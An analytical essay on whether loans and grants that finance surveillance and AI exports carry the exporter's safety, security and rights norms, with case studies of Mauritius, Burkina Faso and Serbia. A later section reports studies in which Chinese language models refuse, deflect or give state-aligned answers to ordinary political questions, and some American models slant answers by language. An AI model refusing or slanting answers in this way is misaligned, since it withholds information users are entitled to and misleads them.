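# Do AI exports financed by governments carry the exporter's safety and rights norms?

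## How government financing is tied to a technology purchase

Governments often lend money to foreign buyers to buy the lender country's products. A state that lacks the cash for a railway, a power station or a police camera network can borrow from a public bank in the country that makes the equipment and spend the loan there. Economists call this tied finance, meaning a loan, credit or grant that the recipient must spend on goods or services from the lender's country. Chinese state lenders have financed police surveillance systems this way in Mauritius, Burkina Faso and Tajikistan, among other places. In November 2026 the United States began designating packages of AI technology for export, under a programme that can include government financing.

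People disagree about which of the exporter's norms, if any, come with the equipment. Exporting countries may expect a system to work reliably and without harm, keep adversaries out, and not be used to violate people's rights. According to the leverage argument, a lender can obtain such safeguards because the recipient wants the money. According to the misuse argument, cheap credit mainly puts powerful tools into the hands of governments that abuse them. Both arguments make assumptions about who holds the money, who owes it and who could do without it. Examining how an actual deal works can partly test these assumptions.

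### A deal from start to finish

In the simplest arrangement, a ministry in the buying country signs a supply contract with a foreign company, then a loan agreement with a public bank in that company's home country. As the equipment arrives and the ministry approves the invoices, the bank pays the supplier directly, so the money may never leave the lender's country. The buying country's taxpayers repay the loan over the next ten or twenty years. Because the supplier is paid early, the bank bears most of the risk that the borrowing government will fail to repay.

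A project in Burkina Faso comes close to this. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 560 million government concessional loan*, the country's Ministry of Security signed the loan in September 2020 with the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), a state-owned bank that carries out government policy. The loan pays for an $80 million contract with two Chinese companies, the telecommunications manufacturer Huawei and a state-owned construction company, for about 800 kilometres of fibre-optic network and 900 surveillance cameras.

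AidData is a research group at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. Chinese lenders publish few of their terms, so its staff piece them together from government documents, company statements and press reports. Some amounts are estimates. When Parks, Escobar and colleagues (2025) know only the price of the supply contract, they assume that a China Eximbank buyer's credit covers 85% of it, as they explain in *Tracking Loans and Grants from China to Low-, Middle-, and High-Income Countries*. They note each such estimate in its entry.

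The loan for the Safe City project in Mauritius has no such note, and it was arranged less directly. AidData records that faults in an earlier camera system led to the project, and in 2015 Huawei made the government an unsolicited bid. In December 2017 the Mauritian police signed two leases with Mauritius Telecom, an operator in which the state holds a minority stake. Mauritius Telecom, rather than a ministry, then became the borrower. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer’s credit for Safe City Project* dates the loan agreement to 1 April 2018. The loan was to cover part of the contract with Huawei. It carries 2% interest and a 20-year maturity, with a seven-year grace period before repayments of principal, which run from March 2025 to March 2038.

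Taxpayers support this loan in two ways. The government guaranteed it, so the treasury must pay if Mauritius Telecom cannot. The police budget also pays Mauritius Telecom rent: a $13 million advance, then $16.6 million a year for seven years and $21.6 million a year for thirteen, plus smaller sums for radios and camera poles. The total is $465.3 million before tax, more than six times the loan. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the leases cover twenty years of service and the loan covers only part of the original contract, but the loan alone greatly understates what the system costs the public. The police told the National Audit Office that non-disclosure clauses prevented them from handing over the leases. The auditors saw only extracts and called the constitutionality of those clauses questionable.

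The Mauritius police force's purchase was to include 4,000 "smart" cameras along roads and in public places, a radio network, 4,500 smartphones and a command centre. This is a typical safe city system, a police package of networked cameras, face or number-plate recognition and a central control room. The United States now promotes a broader "full-stack" package that combines hardware, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications. A health ministry could buy one as easily as a police force could.

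### The instruments, and why states offer them

The Mauritius loan is a buyer's credit, in which the bank lends to the foreign purchaser. Under a seller's credit, the bank lends to the exporter, who can then let the customer pay over time. A concessional loan has easier terms than a market loan, such as lower interest, a longer maturity or a period without repayments. A buyer's credit can also be concessional, as the Mauritius loan is.

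*Chinese Export Credit Policies and Programmes* (Skarp 2015), a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes two kinds of loan from China Eximbank. A government concessional loan follows from a framework agreement between the two governments. A preferential buyer's credit is a contract between the bank and the foreign buyer, which the authorities then approve. Tajikistan used both for its Safe City project in 2013. AidData lists a concessional loan at 1.5% interest with an 11-year grace period and a buyer's credit at 2% with a nine-year grace period, together worth $20.9 million.

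A loan guarantee is a promise to repay the lender if the borrower does not. Either the buyer's government or the exporter's can give one. In Mauritius, the buyer's government did. When an exporting state guarantees a commercial bank's loan to a foreign customer, its taxpayers bear the loss if the customer defaults.

An export credit agency is a public body, or a private company acting for the state, that lends, guarantees or insures so that foreign buyers can buy from its country. The OECD's *Export credits* separates "official financing support", such as direct loans, from "pure cover", meaning insurance or guarantees for loans by private banks. In China, China Eximbank lends, and a state insurer called Sinosure covers other banks' loans. Skarp found that, for longer-term cover, Sinosure generally required Chinese content of at least 60% of the contract value, with lower thresholds for ships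 and civil works. A content rule like this ties a loan to purchases from the exporting country, just as a clause naming the supplier would.

States offer this financing chiefly to win orders. A foreign government comparing two camera networks of similar quality may well choose the one that comes with a loan. Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, advertises a 2009 case in which its credit to a foreign telecom operator, insured by Sinosure, helped a Chinese equipment maker win business when other financing was scarce. Public lenders also accept buyers and repayment periods that private banks avoid. Some serve foreign policy as well. In a passage Skarp quotes, China Eximbank includes diplomacy in its mandate alongside industry and trade.

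### How much of the loan is a gift

A loan at 2% interest is partly a gift if the market rate is higher, and the grant element measures the size of that gift. The OECD's *Draft updated Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System* (2026) define it as the face value of a loan minus the present value of all the borrower's payments, as a percentage of the face value. Present value is what future payments are worth today. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar due in a year has a present value of about 91 cents.

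Let r be the interest rate, d the discount rate, G the grace period and M the maturity, both in years. If the borrower repays the principal in equal yearly instalments after the grace period, then

```
P = [(1+d)^-G - (1+d)^-M] / [d(M-G)]

grant element = (1 - r/d)(1 - P)
```

P is the present value of the principal repayments on a one-dollar loan. If the loan charged interest at rate d, the borrower's payments would be worth one dollar today in total, so the interest would be worth 1 − P. Interest at the lower rate r is worth r/d of that amount, or (r/d)(1 − P). Subtracting the principal and interest from the dollar gives the formula, 1 − P − (r/d)(1 − P).

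The Mauritius loan has an interest rate (r) of 2%, a grace period (G) of 7 years and a maturity (M) of 20 years. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of the principal repayments, as a share of the loan, is P = (0.513 − 0.149) / 1.3 = 0.28, and the grant element is 0.8 × 0.72, or about 58%. At 5%, P rises to 0.51 and the grant element of the same contract falls to 0.6 × 0.49, or about 29%.

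AidData gives 56.0% rather than 58% because of the timing of payments. Half-yearly instalments, with the first due exactly when the grace period ends, reproduce AidData's number at a 10% rate. The same method is used below for Mauritius and for the Burkina Faso loan, which charges 1% interest over 20 years with five years' grace.

| Discount rate | Where aid statistics use it | Mauritius | Burkina Faso |
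|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The older test of what counts as aid | 56% | 60% |
| 9% | Loans to the poorest countries | 52% | 56% |
| 7% | Loans to lower middle-income countries | 41% | 47% |
| 6% | Loans to upper middle-income countries | 35% | 42% |
| 5% | Loans to global institutions and development banks | 28% | 35% |

The Burkina Faso loan is more generous than the Mauritius loan at every discount rate in the table, although AidData puts both at 56%. AidData's figure for Burkina Faso matches a 9% discount rate, while its figure for Mauritius matches a 10% rate.

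A loan used to count as aid if its grant element reached 25% at the 10% rate, according to a UK government technical note. The OECD's aid committee now uses the lower, graduated rates in the table, but the 10% rate is still used elsewhere, for instance in a debt-statistics series that ONE, an anti-poverty campaign group, relies on.

The lender and the borrower face different interest rates, so no single rate is correct for valuing the loan. Suppose that China Eximbank can raise money at 3% and that Mauritius Telecom would otherwise have paid 10%. The loan's terms then cost the bank about 11% of its face value, roughly $8 million, and are worth about $41 million to the borrower. Both rates are hypothetical, but a gap of this kind makes tied finance attractive to an exporting state, which can give the borrower a large benefit at a small cost to itself. The borrower's rate is the one that matters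 for the leverage argument. A government that can borrow elsewhere at 4% gives up much less by refusing the loan than one whose alternative is 10%, so it has less reason to accept terms it dislikes.

### The OECD rules, which do not bind China

Exporting states that compete by offering cheap credit can end up subsidising each other's customers. To limit this, a group of them agreed on common terms in 1978. The current version, the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026), is a "Gentlemen's Agreement", not a treaty. Its participants are the European Union and ten states: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye, Japan, Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

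For ordinary export credits, the Arrangement requires the buyer to pay at least 15% up front, caps the repayment term at 15 years in most sectors and sets minimum interest rates. Financing on easier terms is tied aid, which must meet stricter tests. Its concessionality level (the grant element, calculated with a discount rate that follows government bond yields in the loan's currency) must be at least 35%, or 50% for the least developed countries. A participant may not give tied aid to a country whose income per head exceeds the ceiling for lower middle-income countries, or for a project that should be commercially viable, meaning one that could cover its costs and service its debt at market prices or find finance on ordinary terms. Neither restriction applies to the least developed countries or to most aid with a concessionality level of 80% or more, and very small projects are exempt from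 the viability test.

The minimum forbids a modest subsidy but permits a large one because a little aid mixed into a commercial loan is a cheap way to take an order from a competitor, while a loan that is half gift is expensive enough to discourage this. The OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) traces the 35% minimum to 1987, when the participants also replaced the flat 10% discount rate with market-based rates. The limits on countries and projects followed in 1992, to steer tied aid towards countries that commercial lenders avoid.

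Neither surveillance loan would have met the rules easily. The World Bank classed Mauritius as upper middle-income in 2018, so a participant could have offered it tied aid only with at least 80% concessionality or by special exception. No discount rate in the table brings the loan near 80%, and its term is far too long for an ordinary export credit. Burkina Faso may receive tied aid because it is one of the least developed countries, but its loan is only 35% concessional at a 5% discount rate, below the required 50%.

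China is not obliged to apply these tests. Skarp noted in 2015 that it had become one of the largest providers of export credits without joining the Arrangement, and it is still not on the 2026 list of participants. The Arrangement allows participants to match an outsider's terms once they have made reasonable efforts to verify that a government backs the offer. A Western agency bidding against a 20-year Chinese loan may therefore offer similar terms after notifying the other participants. The UK government (2026) reported in April that the heads of the G7 export credit agencies had agreed to work together on further modernising the Arrangement and had discussed tied aid and AI.

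Nearly all of these rules limit how cheaply a participant may lend, and they set no conditions on what the buyer does with the goods. The main exception is the Arrangement's ban on support for new coal-fired power plants without carbon capture. That ban shows the participants can rule out a class of exports for reasons unrelated to fair competition, but their list of prohibitions does not include surveillance equipment.

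## What it means for an export to carry norms

The OECD rules let a government attach its own terms to a deal it finances. Norway did so in Serbia, where its foreign ministry paid for a project between 2017 and 2021, worth at least $678,688, to help the interior ministry fight organised crime. Part of the money bought UFED, a tool from the Israeli company Cellebrite that unlocks phones and copies their contents. This was not tied finance, since the United Nations Office for Project Services (UNOPS) chose the equipment through an open international competition. The case is still useful because outsiders have read much of the paperwork. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) draws on letters, agreements and project records, many of them obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and on forensic examination of activists' phones.

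### Safety, security and rights come apart

In August 2018 the Norwegian embassy in Belgrade suspended the delivery. Its deputy head wrote that Norway could not support projects that might let sensitive data fall into the wrong hands. The Serbian ministry promised to cooperate on information security, and UNOPS handed over the equipment in June 2019. Norway had held back the equipment until it got a commitment to a security norm, a rule that adversaries must be kept out of a system. It does not seem to have done the same for a rights norm, a rule that officials must not use the system to violate people's rights. Amnesty International could not establish that the embassy or UNOPS had assessed the risk to human rights. Serbian police later used Cellebrite's tools on the phones of journalists and protest organisers who never faced charges.

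An export can also carry a safety norm (that a system must work reliably and without harm) but no rights norm. When Amnesty International asked UNOPS about human rights, the agency replied that the equipment had helped Serbia's forensic laboratories renew their accreditation, and described this contribution as having "human rights dimensions". Accreditation is a useful check that a laboratory's results are dependable, but dependable results do not protect a journalist whose messages are copied. If the embassy had never raised data security, the grant might have carried only this safety norm.

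Cellebrite's licence terms include a rights norm but do nothing for security. The company says it licenses the tool only for lawful use, which requires a warrant or the owner's consent. But the tool gets into phones through software flaws unknown to the manufacturers, and other phones that have them stay exposed until someone finds and fixes the flaws. Amnesty International and Google traced one such flaw from a Serbian activist's phone to a component in millions of Android devices. Qualcomm, which makes the component, released a fix in October 2024.

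### Signing a rule, adopting it and keeping it

A recipient can take on a norm to three degrees. It may accept a contract or licence that contains the norm. It may adopt the norm in law or in the procedures its officials must follow. Or its officials may follow the norm in practice, even when breaking it would be convenient.

Serbia's criminal procedure code requires the police and the security agency (BIA) to judge whether special measures such as secret surveillance are necessary and proportionate. Amnesty International found no evidence that they did so before using the tools on activists, which suggests that they did not follow the rule in practice.

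The case of Ivan Bjelić, an environmental activist, is harder to classify. In December 2023 police took him off a bus, showed him a written order to unlock his phone and kept it for several hours. Forensic traces show that they used UFED on it. He faced no charge. Under Serbian case law, searching a seized phone does not count as secret surveillance, so the police could say that they had followed the law and therefore Cellebrite's condition. Amnesty International considers the search illegitimate because the authorities were using accusations of terrorism and sedition against a peaceful protester. Both can be right, because a condition requiring "lawful use" depends on the recipient's law and permits any abuse that law permits.

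A deal carries a norm only if it affects what the recipient does. Norway meant its project to help Serbia meet the European Union's entry requirements. If Serbia had tightened its surveillance law in those years, the prospect of membership would probably have explained more of the change than a grant of under a million dollars. It is also hard to find out what a recipient does. Outsiders can usually read a statute and sometimes a contract, but Amnesty International's technicians had to examine about two dozen phones to learn what the police did in Serbia. Claims that a deal brought safeguards will therefore tend to rest on signed documents.

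### Five carriers

Conditions in the loan or contract are the most familiar way for an export to carry norms. Some conditions limit what the recipient may do with the system, as Cellebrite's warrant requirement does. Norway's foreign ministry held that misuse, if confirmed, would violate the agreed purpose of its support. Recipients sign these terms, but whether they comply depends on what the lender can find out and what it can still withhold, which a later section covers.

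A safeguard built into a product can work without a promise from anyone. In August 2024 BIA officers took an activist's unlocked phone out of an interview room, connected it to a computer and tried at least twice to install an application. Google's security software required a PIN that they did not have. Amnesty International strongly believes that they were trying to install spyware and that this check may have stopped them. A product's design can also make a safeguard impossible. Amnesty wants a permanent ban on Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, arguing that it takes everything on a phone and hides the traces that an auditor would need.

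Training and legal advice are meant to change the recipient's procedures and habits. The Norwegian project was supposed to train and certify 30 forensic staff, but UNOPS cancelled that part at the Serbian ministry's request and delivered the hardware anyway. Amnesty International argues that the project should also have included regular independent monitoring and work on Serbia's surveillance law. That may be right, but the ministry had declined the training and might have declined the legal work too.

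A supplier may keep some control after the sale through licences, software updates or remote services. Cellebrite announced in February 2025 that it had stopped "relevant customers" in Serbia from using its products, but according to SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*, the interior ministry renewed its licences two months later.

Finally, an exporter can choose which buyers are eligible. Cellebrite stopped doing business with some of the countries where its tools had raised suspicions of political misuse, a group that included Belarus, Myanmar and China. Since 2015, Norway's policy has been to consider a government's willingness to respect human rights before giving it aid, but an evaluation of Norwegian aid from 2018 to 2022 found that many projects had weak human rights risk assessments or none. Eligibility rules can keep a tool away from an abusive government,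 but they change that government's conduct only if it reforms to qualify.

### Wiretapping without the court

Many states require telephone companies to build an interception interface into their networks that lets police listen to a particular customer's calls. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires two safeguards before a tap can begin: a court order or other lawful authority, and action by one of the telephone company's own employees. European standards bodies specified similar interfaces, and manufacturers sell them as an ordinary part of network equipment. In 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German joint venture, supplied an interception capability and a monitoring centre to Iran's telecommunications company.

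Such a sale delivers the interception interface but not the court that oversees its use. A law in the buyer's country does not necessarily fill that gap. Russian law required a judge to authorise interception, yet in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) the European Court of Human Rights found that the security services had direct technical access to mobile networks and did not need to show operators the authorisation. Operators therefore could not see or refuse unauthorised interception.

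Engineers could try to build the safeguard into the system, for example by making each wiretap require a digital key that only a judge holds. This would work only where judges are independent, because an interior ministry that can tell the judge what to do effectively controls the key. Logs that nobody can alter have the same weakness, since an independent body has to read them. Built-in features therefore carry this norm badly. Contract conditions do too, because "lawful" means whatever the buyer's law allows, as already seen in Serbia.

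The remaining way for an exporter to apply its norms is to choose its buyers, which is imprecise. If a state makes interception a condition of an operator's licence, a manufacturer that refuses to supply the interface may have to refuse to sell the whole telephone system. The interface can also weaken security. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders activated the interception software in Vodafone's Greek network and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

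### Home rules that stop at the border

An exporting country's domestic rules show what norms it holds, but they may not bind its exporters abroad. The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of practices, including some forms of social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Whether a company may export a banned system depends on the Act's scope, because no provision settles the question directly. The text in AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws, forbids companies to place such systems on the market or put them into service, and defines both terms by reference to the Union. The Act also covers foreign operators when people use a system's output inside the Union, a point AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, stresses in its account of the bans.

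On this reading, a European company that may not supply a social-scoring system to a ministry in Lisbon could supply one to a ministry outside the Union, provided that nobody used the results in Europe. If the company ran the system itself from an office in the Union, the Act might still apply, because it covers operators established there. A separate 2021 EU regulation partly closes the gap by letting national authorities require a licence to export cyber-surveillance products that may be used for internal repression, but it covers a narrower class of goods. The bans also have exemptions within the Union, and the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes among them.

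In March 2025, China's cyberspace regulator and police ministry issued rules on facial recognition. The rules apply to the processing of facial information "within the People's Republic of China", according to *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), a translation by Georgetown's CSET. They depend on where the processing happens, whatever the manufacturer's nationality, so they don't cover a Chinese camera network that identifies faces on a server in Ouagadougou. If the operator sent the images to a server in China, the rules would seem to apply, unless the purpose was research or training algorithms, which they exempt.

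Neither government's domestic law therefore serves as an export condition. But a lender could copy its home rules into a loan agreement, and the recipient would then be obliged to the lender to follow the same limits that bind the lender's own police.

### Censorship that arrives without a loan

Chinese language models are the reverse of the facial-recognition case because they carry a domestic rule abroad, even though it has no legal force there. Chinese measures that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit them from producing content that incites subversion or separatism. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. The measures exempt services that are not open to the public in mainland China, an exemption that *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a Chinese-language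 news digest, discusses. But a company usually trains a model once and offers it everywhere.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, while the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were probably not just weaker. The Chinese model that refused least predated the 2023 measures. Pan and Xu point out that this model also had academic origins, and that such a comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the difference.

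Those models date from 2023 and early 2025, and refusals have since become a poorer guide. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested current systems for the evaluation company Vals AI and found that recent Chinese models, apart from DeepSeek's, rarely refused political questions. Many of their answers endorsed the official position instead, but some were openly critical. When asked whether China violates human rights, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that deflection and partial answers, which a count of refusals would miss, made up 23% of Chinese-language answers on politics and 2% of English ones.

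Testers disagree about how much this affects people who do not write in Chinese. Ozerov found a weaker lean in English, Russian and Spanish, and a still weaker one when the instructions said the model was working for a company in the United States. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers three Chinese chatbots and about 30 topics, found almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, reported a more awkward result for foreign buyers. When its researchers asked about human rights or opposition movements in other countries, the Kimi model switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter.

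An export can carry norms without a lender. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models, according to figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face reported by Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. People who download Qwen make no promise to Beijing about political content, and their parliaments have passed no such rule, but Qwen's restrictions on that content still apply by default. In Serbia, by contrast, officials accepted a rule and did not keep it.

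They can also remove much of it. Interpretic AI, a company that publishes an altered version of one Qwen model, reported that the original censored 98 of 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, while the altered version censored 4. Another language model judged the answers, and no outsider had reproduced the result by the start of November 2026. Ozerov also found a weaker lean in some modified Qwen models, although the original lean could still "creep out". A built-in norm therefore mainly constrains users who do not notice it or do not mind it.

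Norms can sometimes spread without even the exporting company's involvement. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Chinese regulators have no say over those models, and the slant most likely came from their training text. When a state buys a financed package that contains a language model, the loan therefore explains only the norms that a free download of the model would not have brought. The norms that spread are also not always protective, and this one limits what people can find out.

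### The premises of the two arguments

For a given deal, the leverage argument needs five premises.

1. Financing decides the purchase.
2. The lender asks for conditions on use.
3. The lender can see whether the recipient keeps them.
4. The lender acts on a breach while it still holds something that the recipient wants.
5. The recipient cannot get the same system elsewhere without the conditions.

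Each closes off a way for the recipient to take the system and ignore the norm. Timing matters most for the fourth, because by the time anyone misuses the cameras, the lender has usually paid the supplier and is waiting for repayment. The lender can avoid some of this problem by using its influence once, before delivery, to insist on a design that the recipient cannot easily change. It then has less need to monitor or threaten the recipient, although it still cannot secure a safeguard that depends on an honest court.

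The misuse argument has four.

1. Financing brings systems to governments that would not otherwise have them.
2. Those governments are disposed to misuse them.
3. The systems add to what the governments could already do.
4. No effective safeguard comes with them.

Norway's grant fits this argument fairly well. Project records indicate that the donation was essential to setting up the ministry's system for analysing phones. The authorities could install spyware on at least two phones only because Cellebrite's product had unlocked them first. The training disappeared, and the licence terms did not prevent abuse. However, Serbia might have bought the tool without the grant. In 2022 the interior ministry put out its own tender for four years of Cellebrite licences, so the grant may only have provided the tool a few years earlier. This is also a single case, known because investigators went looking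 for abuse, so it cannot show how often financed equipment is misused like this.

Both arguments depend on the loan affecting whether the recipient gets the system, which their supporters may overlook. If the recipient would have bought it anyway, the lender has little power over the recipient and is less to blame for the result. A rival supplier that imposes no conditions also weakens both arguments, because its offer undercuts the lender's bargaining position and makes misuse harder to trace to the lender's money. An official who defends an unconditional loan by saying that a competitor would have made the sale has largely given up the claim that loans give the lender influence.

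Both arguments can be partly true of the same deal. Until June 2019, Norway held equipment that Serbia wanted, and it used this leverage to get a promise about data security. It asked for no comparable promise on rights, and when evidence of abuse came out in 2024, it had already delivered the equipment and could no longer withhold it.

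## Whether financing decides what governments buy

Serbia's later tender for Cellebrite licences is some evidence that it would have bought the tool without Norway's grant, and most deals leave less evidence than that. Knowing what a loan changed requires knowing what the government would have done without it: bought the same system later, bought a smaller one, bought from someone else, or bought nothing. Economists have long studied how tied finance affects the price and the choice of supplier, but they know much less about whether the buyer would otherwise have bought nothing, as both arguments assume.

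### What tying adds to the price

When a loan is tied to purchases from one country, companies there face less competition and can charge more than they would in an open tender. The usual estimate of the extra cost, 15 to 30%, goes back to a 1991 survey by the Dutch economist Catrinus Jepma for the OECD's Development Centre. Jepma drew on studies of particular countries and projects, which compared what a recipient paid for tied goods with the price of similar goods on the open market. Earlier studies include a paper on tying by the economist Jagdish Bhagwati and a report on Chile's tied credits, both in UNCTAD's *Problems and Policies of Financing*, a volume from a 1968 United Nations trade conference.

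The background note to the OECD's *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001, revised 2026) still puts the extra cost of tied aid at "as much as 15 to 30 percent", without giving a method or date. The estimate therefore describes aid contracts from a generation ago. The extra cost also varies with the goods. The OECD's *The Development Effectiveness of Food Aid* conservatively put it at 30% or more on average for food sent in kind, but food is bulky and widely traded. A police camera network is harder to price because much of the bill is for software, installation and support, and there may be no open-market price to compare it with.

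The mark-up matters because it eats into the gift in the loan. If the tied price is a fraction m above the open-market price, and the loan has a grant element g, then a system worth $100 costs the buyer

```
(1 + m)(1 - g) x $100
```

in present value. Take the terms of the Mauritius loan and suppose a mark-up of 30%. For a borrower whose alternative is a loan at 10%, the grant element is 56% and the system costs the equivalent of $57. For a borrower who could raise money at 5%, the grant element is 28% and the cost is $94, so nearly all of the gift has gone back to the supplier. With a 30% mark-up the loan stops being worth taking once the grant element falls below m/(1 + m), or 23%. The real mark-up in Mauritius may have been quite different. Still, a government with good credit gains little from a cheap loan at an inflated price, and it has little reason to buy a system just because a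 loan comes with it.

### Who gets the order

Tied finance moves orders to the lender's companies. *The Additionality Factor in Tied U.S. Development Assistance* (Cooper, 1972), a study for the RAND Corporation, estimated that more than 90% of the money lent under the 1969 US development loan programme turned into American exports that would not have happened without the loans. Earlier researchers had counted only exports paid for by letter of credit. Cooper modelled US exports to each recipient as depending on what the country would have imported anyway and on how much aid it received.

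That was a strong result for the exporter, but it tells us less about the recipient. An additional American export may be a turbine that the recipient would otherwise have bought from West Germany, in which case the loan changed only the supplier. The leverage argument can still hold if the buyer cares which supplier it gets or cannot afford the other one, but the misuse argument is harder to defend.

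Donors have since untied most of their aid, at least on paper. *The Developmental Effectiveness of Untied Aid*, a 2008 study by the British think tank ODI, found that the untied share of bilateral aid rose from about a third in the late 1980s to 73% in 2006. Part of the rise came from more complete reporting. As the share of aid whose status donors did not report fell from 37% in 1999–2001 to 17% in 2004–06, the share they reported as tied also rose, from 9% to 17%.

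More recent figures have changed little. The OECD's aid committee reported that its members formally untied 91.5% of the aid its recommendation covers in 2020. According to *Aid off course*, a 2026 report by the campaign network Eurodad, donors tied 16% to 19% of all bilateral aid in most years from 2010 to 2023, but only 10.8% in 2020, the lowest share in that period, because the pandemic temporarily led to more untied aid. In 2024, according to the OECD, the US untied 75.2% of its aid that the recommendation covers and 68% of its total aid. The recommendation covers only the poorer and more indebted countries, exempts stand-alone technical cooperation, and merely invites lenders outside the committee, such as China, to follow it.

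Suppliers in the donor's country often win contracts even when the aid is formally untied. *Strings still attached*, which used 2018 data, found that they received 52% of untied contract awards, and over 80% for nine donors. Eurodad's *Exposing Tied Aid* reports extreme cases of 95%. Companies in the donor country probably hear about projects earlier, and consultants tend to write specifications around equipment they know. A lender can therefore steer a purchase without a clause naming the supplier's country, and a US or Chinese AI package could be formally untied and still have only one realistic vendor.

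Whether the money is a grant or a loan may also matter. The OECD's *Untied aid in Development Co-operation* notes that a donor who pays the whole bill has more freedom to set procurement conditions, while a borrower who must repay is better placed to bargain. On that reasoning, Norway, which gave Serbia a grant, could have asked for more than China Eximbank could have asked of Mauritius.

Chinese lenders have openly used credit to win technology orders. In 2004, China Development Bank lent Huawei $10 billion for its overseas expansion and Nigeria borrowed $200 million to buy Huawei equipment, according to a World Bank paper quoted in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. In Kenya, Huawei and the ICT ministry together conceived the Konza project, a $172.7 million data centre and safe city system that was to be funded by a concessional loan. When a supplier helps conceive a project, financing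 may be why the project was proposed at all, as well as why that supplier won the order. The evidence for this is a few anecdotes, though, and Kenya's government had been planning the wider Konza development since 2008.

### Cheap credit for telephone exchanges

Something similar happened with telephone exchanges in the 1980s, but with more lenders. Developing countries were replacing electromechanical exchanges with digital ones, and manufacturers in France, Sweden, West Germany, Japan, Canada and the United States all wanted the orders. Their governments backed them with mixed credits, which combine an export loan with aid money to bring the interest well below the market rate. In 1986 the US Congress gave the Export-Import Bank of the United States a fund for matching such offers, known as the "war chest".

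China was one of the main buyers. Its telephone exchanges, many of them bought with foreign government loans, came from so many sources that its engineers spoke of "seven countries, eight systems". The eight kinds of exchange did not work well together.

The credits clearly influenced which company won a given city. It is much less clear that they decided whether the city got telephones, because every serious bidder had government backing and the offers largely cancelled out. The credits also didn't give any one lender much influence over the buyer. A ministry with four subsidised offers could play the lenders against each other, even though they were allies with broadly similar politics.

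In the early 1990s, exporting governments agreed to limit tied credits for richer countries and commercially viable projects. ODI traces the limits to the Helsinki package of 1991, which the OECD's aid committee matched in 1992. Telephone exchanges earn money from every call, so most orders for them counted as commercially viable and did not qualify for tied credits.

A police camera network earns no revenue, except perhaps from traffic fines, so it easily passes the same test. The rules that eased the competition over telephones were meant to limit commercial distortion, and by that standard surveillance is one of the less objectionable things to subsidise.

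### Staying with the first supplier

Even if a loan settles only the first purchase, it can shape later ones. A camera mount or power unit from one manufacturer may not fit another's cameras, so a police force with 4,000 cameras of one make will replace broken ones with the same make. Software ties the buyer to the supplier more closely, because the command centre's program controls the cameras, stores the video and runs the searches, and the supplier sells the licences and updates. A face-recognition program also turns each photograph into a string of numbers that usually only that program can read, so a ministry that changes vendor has to process its whole watch list again from the original images, if it kept them. Maintenance also favours the original supplier, because the technicians have trained on its system and the contract may allow only the supplier's staff to repair it.

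A rival can win the next contract only if it saves the government more than the cost of switching. Suppose the present supplier charges $3 million a year to maintain a camera network, a rival offers the same service for $2 million, and switching would cost $15 million. The ministry would need fifteen years to recover that cost, longer than most cameras last. The present supplier can therefore charge more than its rivals without losing the contract. An exporting state that subsidises the first system may gain years of later sales that need no subsidy.

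Lock-in has limits. Many manufacturers follow ONVIF, an industry standard that lets one company's software receive video from another's cameras, although more advanced functions do not always work across brands. Equipment also wears out, and a new minister may decide to replace the system. Some lock-in comes from contracts, such as the Mauritian police's twenty-year leases, and would exist with any technology.

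Lock-in makes the effect of financing harder to measure. If a subsidised system in 2012 leads to an unsubsidised extension in 2019, a researcher who looks only at the second deal will miss the subsidy's role.

### Who buys surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and two other economists, last revised in April 2025, provides the fullest evidence on who buys. It covers cross-border deals in facial recognition and related surveillance technology from 2008 to 2021. The economists started with 1,300 documents on government purchases listed in a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. They used software to extract the buyer, seller and year from each document, and research assistants checked the results. Of the 1,300 documents, 313 recorded an actual deal. The economists then searched the websites and press coverage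 of every company in the report, and of the surveillance AI companies in a large commercial database.

The final dataset contains 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had the most deals, 250, followed by the United States with 215. Among the hundred largest economies, which most of the analysis covers, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. China also had the most smart-city deals, 158, followed by Germany with 124.

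Counts alone can mislead. China exports almost everything to almost everyone, and poorer countries buy fewer advanced products of any kind. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods in customs statistics, covering fields such as robotics, drones and genomics. For China's exports, their equation amounts to

```
T = b0 + b1*A + b2*S + b3*(A x S) + controls
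```

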